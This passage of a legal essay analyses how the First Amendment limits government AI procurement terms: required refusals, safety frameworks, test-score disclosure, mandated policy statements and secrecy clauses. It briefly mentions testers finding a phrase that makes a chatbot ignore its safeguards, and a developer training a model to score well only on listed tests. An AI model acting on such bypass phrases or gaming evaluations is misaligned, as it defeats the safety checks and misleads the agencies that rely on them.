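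Requiring a passing score changes the analysis because the clause can become a duty to refuse certain content. Suppose the agency will accept a model only if it gives no useful help with making a nerve agent in 99 of 100 attempts. A model capable of helping would have to refuse in order to pass. If a law imposed that duty on every model, it would probably face strict scrutiny, provided courts treat model output as speech. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* lists some exceptions to First Amendment protection, including defamation, incitement, true threats and obscenity, but technical instructions do not fit neatly into any of them.

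A rule could survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding review and still upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups training and expert advice, even on peaceful activities. A narrow rule against step-by-step help with mass-casualty weapons would have a good chance of surviving, but broader rules would not. In July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Mike Masnick of Techdirt dislikes the tools but considers the law far too broad.

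A duty to remove refusals works in the opposite direction. The Department of War's demand that it be allowed to use models for any lawful purpose could become such a duty if a model had learned to refuse a military task and the department insisted that the developer retrain it to comply.

Özden treats the two duties alike because in both cases the government overrides values that a developer chose. He imagines one law that forbids anyone to train a civilian robot to kill people, and another that requires AI models to support the current administration. He would apply strict scrutiny to both, since he thinks the risk of state propaganda is worse than making safety laws harder to write. A developer that won against the Pentagon on this argument would therefore set a precedent for other developers that object to safety rules.

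He suggests that legislators could partly avoid the problem by regulating results. For example, a law that forbids civilian robots from killing people regulates a result, so a company could comply by adding a mechanical lock or a software filter instead of changing how it trains the robot. This approach works well for physical acts and for AI agents that break into computers, but less well for chatbots, because the result the law forbids is itself text.

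The two duties also differ in how a developer can comply. A developer can often add refusals with a filter outside the model, but it cannot use a filter to remove a refusal that the model learned in training. Removing one usually means retraining, which Özden says the First Amendment protects. GSA's abandoned March draft drew a similar line, since it did not require retraining. The government can point to mass-casualty weapons when it demands a refusal, but it would struggle to explain why every customer's model must lose one.

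These differences matter less for the agency's own copy. An agency may specify a chatbot that refuses to discuss nerve agents, or one that discusses them freely with its weapons inspectors, and the developer may decline to make either. Anthropic already trained Claude Gov to refuse less than its public models. Requiring a passing score for the purchased model is therefore a product specification, especially if the developer can meet it with a filter. If the agency demanded the same score for every model the company sells, it would be using a contract to decide which answers chatbots may give the public. If courts treat those answers as speech, the rule from *Alliance for Open Society* would then apply, and the agency would have to show that a law could impose the same limit.

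## Disclosure, certification and company-wide commitments under the law of December 2026

Clauses A and B require a developer to test and secure a model. Clauses C and D require it to make statements, and the law treats some required statements much more leniently than others. Suppose the developer sells the agency a chatbot and also makes a model that designs proteins. The agency could demand four kinds of statement:

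- Facts about the product, for the agency. The developer reports that the chatbot completed 34 of 50 hacking tasks.
- Facts about other products, for the agency. The developer reports how the protein model scored on tests for help with biological weapons.
- Published facts. The developer posts either set of scores on its website.
- Published opinions or risk assessments. The developer announces which dangers it considers severe and how much risk it finds acceptable.

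The test report in Clause C gives the agency facts about the product. The safety framework in the same clause is published and contains both facts, such as which tests the company runs, and judgments, such as how dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back. The framework also covers the protein model. Clause D, the policy favoring AI regulation, requires a political opinion.

### Compelled facts and compelled opinions

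Under *FAIR*, an agency may put a disclosure duty in a contract if a law could impose the same duty on every developer. *Zauderer* provides the most lenient test for such a law. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe court costs.

The Supreme Court's decision in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) shows the limits of that test. The case concerned a California law on clinics that mainly serve pregnant women. Many of these clinics try to discourage abortion. The law required licensed clinics to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and unlicensed clinics to say that they had no medical license. The Court ruled 5–4 that both notices probably violated the First Amendment.

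The first notice did not qualify for the lenient test, because it described the state's services instead of the clinic's and because abortion is a controversial subject. The second was a true statement about the clinic itself, but the Court held that it would fail even the lenient test. California had not shown that patients were confused about which clinics had licenses. The notice also imposed a heavy burden, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

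Justice Thomas also wrote for the majority that the Court did not question the legality of "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". A law requiring developers to disclose test scores fits that description fairly well. The government would still have to show that the danger it was addressing was real and not "purely hypothetical". That is easier to show for cyberattacks, given the 2026 reports of AI agents hacking companies, than for weapons that nobody is known to have built with a chatbot's help.

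A law requiring a full safety framework is harder to defend because of the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had ordered large social media companies to report to its attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and four other kinds of content, and what they did about each. The trial judge upheld this as a factual account of existing policies, but the appeals court reversed. Judge Milan Smith wrote that a company's terms of service might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those terms and its reasons for them were not. He applied strict scrutiny, and the state did not argue that the law could survive it.

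California had pointed out that the law did not require companies to have a policy on any of these subjects, only to describe any policy they had. Smith thought this did not change the nature of the speech. He was also unpersuaded that the law was only a transparency measure, asking "transparency into what?" He noted that a law could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations, and some customers would care, but that would not make the disclosure commercial speech.

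Smith suggested that California could have asked for less, such as a sample of removed posts or whether a company moderated a type of content at all, though he did not promise that either would be lawful. He also left undecided whether the state could make companies disclose their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. The part of a safety framework that lists a developer's tests and who approves a release resembles those undecided provisions, while the explanation of which risks are severe, and why, is closer to what the court rejected.

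In November 2026, the same court divided two climate laws in a similar way. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions, including indirect emissions from sources they do not own, such as suppliers. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California collect figures for companies' own emissions and the energy they buy. It held that the duties to report other indirect emissions and climate risks probably violate the First Amendment.

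At oral argument in January, the judges had looked for a way to distinguish standardized data from the "judgment-driven narrative" that SB 261 can require, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. A safety framework looks more like the narrative because it makes a company predict harms that may never happen and explain its plans for them. The government's best answer is that a climate-risk report mostly concerns the company's own finances, while a safety framework concerns the danger the company's products pose to other people and is therefore closer to an ordinary safety warning.

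### The training data case

xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training data law, will show how the court treats facts about AI models in particular. The law lists twelve topics for a developer's summary, including where its data came from, whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether the data includes personal information. Judge Bernal thought this was probably commercial speech because it helps people choose between models. In the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before relying on it. xAI had argued that California was trying to influence the opinions its models express, but he found nothing in the law's text to support that.

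The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not ruled ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny and says even a partial list of its sources would reveal to rivals what data to collect. California calls the required training data summaries factual product disclosures. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The disclosure requirement stays in force while the appeal is pending.

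Outside groups have supported California. The Knight First Amendment Institute says in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief supporting the state with 28 scholars and civil society groups.

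If California wins because the summaries are product facts, a law requiring test scores should also survive in that court, and agencies could rely on *FAIR* to impose the same requirement in contracts. If xAI wins, agencies would have to defend even factual disclosures as part of what they are buying. However, the appeal concerns only a preliminary injunction, so the ruling may not fully settle these questions.

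### When disclosure is part of the deal

An agency can defend the test report in Clause C without winning the argument over mandates. Under *Rust*, it can define its purchase as a chatbot and evidence of how the chatbot behaves. Even *X Corp.* supports this defense, because Smith listed contract negotiations and product warnings among the kinds of speech that courts treat as commercial. Federal agencies already collect product documents from vendors under the 2025 neutrality memo.

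The agency can also ask for the developer's opinion of the product, such as whether it considers the chatbot suitable for processing benefit claims. A city that hires an engineer to inspect a bridge similarly asks whether the engineer thinks it is safe. The agency should not dictate the answer, because a required answer would be useless as evidence and would make the developer say something it may not believe.

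Facts about other products are less clearly part of the purchase. The report in *X Corp.* went to a state official, and the court still treated it as compelled speech, so keeping the protein model's scores private does not remove the First Amendment issue. But buyers have good reasons to ask about more than the item on sale. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract employees at a NASA laboratory objected to a background check that asked about drug treatment. The Supreme Court allowed the check, partly because the government was managing its own operations. The case concerned privacy rather than speech, but it supports asking contractors reasonable questions. The agency's question is reasonable if the other model shares weights or security systems with the chatbot, but a question about an unrelated protein model has little to do with the purchase.

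A contract also weakens a developer's trade secret argument. xAI says AB 2013 takes its secrets without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker made a similar complaint about safety data it had to submit to register its products. The Supreme Court held that a company that submitted data knowing how the government might use and disclose it could not call the disclosure a taking. The same reasoning applies to a developer that signs a contract with clear disclosure terms, and the developer is also paid.

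The agency learns little from requiring the company to publish the chatbot's scores, since it already has the report. It can still defend the publication requirement on the ground that it concerns a product the agency is buying. The Energy Department similarly lets scientists use its supercomputers without charge if they intend to publish their results. For models the agency is not buying, it would need to show that a law could require publication.

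### The dispute over the safety framework

The framework in Clause C raises the most difficult question in the example contract, because it requires published judgments about the developer's whole business.

The developer would first compare the two duties in Clause C, as the Supreme Court compared the spending limit and the required policy in *Alliance for Open Society*. The test report already tells the agency about the chatbot, so the framework must serve some other purpose. The developer would add that it cannot publish a statement of its own views for the agency and then disown them when it speaks for itself. A company that thinks talk of AI catastrophe is exaggerated would have to publish a document organized around the subject. A separate affiliate would not help, because the framework must cover every model the developer makes.

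The agency would answer that the AIDS groups had to adopt the government's opinion, whereas Clause C lets the developer write its own. The developer could say that severe risks are unlikely and that it spends little on them, and it could still campaign against AI regulation. The agency would also compare itself to a carmaker that inspects a supplier's whole quality system before buying its brakes. Because the developer will update the chatbot during the contract, the agency can learn little about next year's version from today's test scores and more from the developer's procedures. Publishing the plan also helps, because outside experts may notice weaknesses that the agency's staff miss, and employees and journalists can tell when the developer departs from it.

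The agency has a strong case for requiring the developer to show it the procedures that apply to the chatbot. Its case for making the developer publish them is much weaker, and its case is weakest for models unrelated to the purchase. The agency might still win, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether the government may pay a company to publish opinions that the company chooses. But the developer has the better argument against Clause C as written, unless a court upholds a law requiring the same framework.

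A duty to test every model is probably safe from a free speech challenge because testing is conduct, but a duty to publish a testing plan is not, even though it costs much less to comply with. An agency that mainly wants a safety practice should therefore require the practice itself. Many large developers would sign Clause C because SB 53 already requires them to publish a framework. The dispute would matter more if a court struck down that requirement and an agency tried to preserve it through contracts.

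### Why Clause D fails

*FAIR* does not save Clause D, because no legislature could order a company to declare that advanced AI should be regulated. The agency also cannot confine the statement to the contract. In *Alliance for Open Society*, the Supreme Court objected that a recipient cannot profess a belief only while it does the funded work, and a developer that has adopted the policy likewise cannot later tell Congress that it has no position.

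An agency might try to fix this with a disclaimer that the developer adopted the policy only because the contract required it. The disclaimer would make the company look insincere, which was one of Chief Justice Roberts's objections to letting the AIDS groups work through affiliates. It could also lead an official to accuse the company of having signed a false certification.

The government had also argued that recipients who tolerated prostitution would undermine its message. Roberts replied that the policy did more than stop recipients from undermining the program, because it made them "pledge allegiance" to the government's goal. The AI agency has a weaker argument, because buying a chatbot sends no message about regulation that the developer could undermine.

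An administration that dislikes regulation could not demand a policy against it either. But the agency can restrict how recipients use its own money. It could forbid a research grant recipient to spend the grant on lobbying for or against AI laws, while leaving the recipient free to lobby with private funds, as the Court allowed for charities in *Regan*.

### Conditions that silence a developer

An agency may instead ask a developer to keep quiet, the opposite of Clause C. The Supreme Court said in *Riley* (1988), a case about professional fundraisers, that the difference between compelled speech and compelled silence has no constitutional significance, and the Ninth Circuit repeated this in *X Corp.* But secrecy terms are often easier to justify than required statements, because the government has real secrets to protect.

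Ordinary confidentiality terms are the safest. If an agency gives the developer network diagrams to install the chatbot, it can forbid the developer to publish them. *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984) supports a limit based on where the information came from. A newspaper sued by a religious group had obtained the names of the group's donors through the lawsuit. The Court upheld an order barring the paper from publishing what it had learned that way, and noted that the paper could still print the same facts if it got them elsewhere. A secrecy clause should likewise leave the developer free to discuss what it knew before the contract or found out on its own.

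Prepublication review requires people to show the government what they have written before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review, though he had promised the agency he would. The government did not claim in court that the book revealed classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court still awarded the government his profits. An agency can use *Snepp* to defend reviewing what engineers who work on classified systems write. It would have trouble extending that review to everything a developer publishes about its commercial models, since most of that has no connection to classified work.

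A federal court rejected a broader review in a case about medical research. In 1991 the National Institutes of Health offered Stanford University a contract to study an artificial heart device, on terms that let an official block publication of preliminary findings. Stanford refused, and the agency chose another university. Judge Harold Greene ruled for Stanford four months after *Rust*. He reasoned that the clinic staff in *Rust* could speak freely about abortion outside the Title X project, while the Stanford researchers could not discuss their results anywhere, even on their own time. He also found the grounds for blocking publication too vague, because they included possible harm to the agency. Greene was a trial judge, so his ruling does not bind other courts, but AI researchers with government grants could use the same argument.

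A ban on publishing test results can be reasonable if it is short and narrow. For example, if testers find a phrase that makes the chatbot ignore its safeguards, the agency could require them to keep it secret for 90 days while the developer fixes the flaw. A permanent ban on publishing any bad result would protect the agency's reputation more than its computers, and a court could compare it to the restriction in *Velazquez* that kept lawyers from challenging welfare laws.

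A promise not to criticize the agency is the hardest silencing term to defend. Baltimore agreed to pay Ashley Overbey $63,000 to settle her claim that police officers had abused her, on the condition that she not talk about the case. When she answered hostile comments online, the city kept half the money. Although she had a lawyer and had agreed to the terms, the Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 in 2019 that her promise was unenforceable because the public's interest in hearing about police misconduct outweighed the city's reasons for buying her silence. A developer that promised never to criticize an agency's use of its chatbot would have a similar defense if the agency stopped paying after an unfavorable interview.

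### Clauses C and D redrafted

A cautious agency could replace Clause C with these terms:

1. "Model" means the version of the chatbot delivered under this contract, with its weights and filters. "Listed tests" means the tests in the appendix.
2. Before delivery, the developer shall report the date of each listed test, the number of attempts, the number of successes and any departure from the test instructions. It need not say whether it considers the results acceptable.
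3. The agency may publish the results in its own name, without trade secrets. The developer may also publish them. For 90 days, neither may publish details that would help someone attack the model.
4. A separately incorporated affiliate of the developer may perform this contract. These duties then bind only the affiliate, which must be able to obtain the information in term 2.
5. If the developer breaks these terms, the agency may end this contract. It may not use the breach to exclude the developer from other contracts or to ask anyone else to stop dealing with it.

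Clause D would become a request for public records. Before delivery, the developer shall give the agency any final decision from the past three years in which a court or regulator found that the model, or an earlier version of it, broke an AI safety law. The developer need not adopt or express any opinion about regulation.

*Rust* supports limiting the duties to the purchased model, and the limit avoids the leverage that the Court rejected in *Alliance for Open Society*. But the agency then learns nothing about the protein model or any system that the developer uses only internally. The new clause would not cover the most dangerous model if the government never buys it.

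Asking only for facts follows *NIFLA* and *X Corp.*, but it leaves the agency without the developer's account of what the facts mean. The agency will know that the chatbot completed 34 of 50 hacking tasks, but not what score would have made the developer cancel the release. An agency with skilled testers can judge the results itself. One without them would have to pay for outside advice or privately ask the developer to assess the chatbot. Asking privately would be lawful but would go beyond this cautious draft.

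Letting the agency publish the results also follows *NIFLA*, where the Court said California could have run its own advertising campaign instead of making the clinics deliver its message. But the public then depends on the agency, which may not want to publicize poor results from a product it has just bought. The developer's freedom to publish reduces that risk only when the company wants the results known. Without a published framework, outsiders also lose a set of promises they could check the company's behavior against.

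The affiliate option comes from *Regan*, and *Rust* suggests that an agency may insist on more separation than the charity in *Regan* needed. The option lets the parent company stay out of the contract entirely. But the parent trains the model and knows the most about it, so an affiliate with a few salespeople might pass on scores it cannot explain. Requiring the affiliate to be able to obtain the test information solves only part of this problem, because the parent has promised the agency nothing.

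Precise definitions address the concern in *Speiser* that people who are unsure of a rule will give up lawful speech to stay safe. Judge Bernal's ruling on AB 2013 also supports them, because he thought "high-level summary" was not very clear by itself but the list of topics after it made the law clear enough. But a fixed list of tests will miss dangers nobody foresaw when the agency wrote it, and a developer may train its model to do well on those tests alone. The agency can add tests when it renews the contract, but the list will usually lag behind the models.

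The new Clause D gives up even more, because few models will have a final ruling against them and most developers will therefore have nothing to hand over. The agency will also learn nothing about whether developers would support safety laws, and under *Alliance for Open Society* it cannot lawfully require that support.

If the only penalty is loss of the contract, the agency is still acting as a buyer, which both courts in Anthropic's litigation accepted it may do. This limit also helps the agency under *Finley*, because a developer that risks only a sale has a weaker complaint about imprecise terms than one that risks a fine. But a company with a $2 million contract and a far more valuable public product may prefer to lose the contract than to report an alarming score. The agency cannot promise immunity from the False Claims Act, so a developer that knowingly reports a false score could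 still owe damages, while one that refuses to report would lose only the sale.
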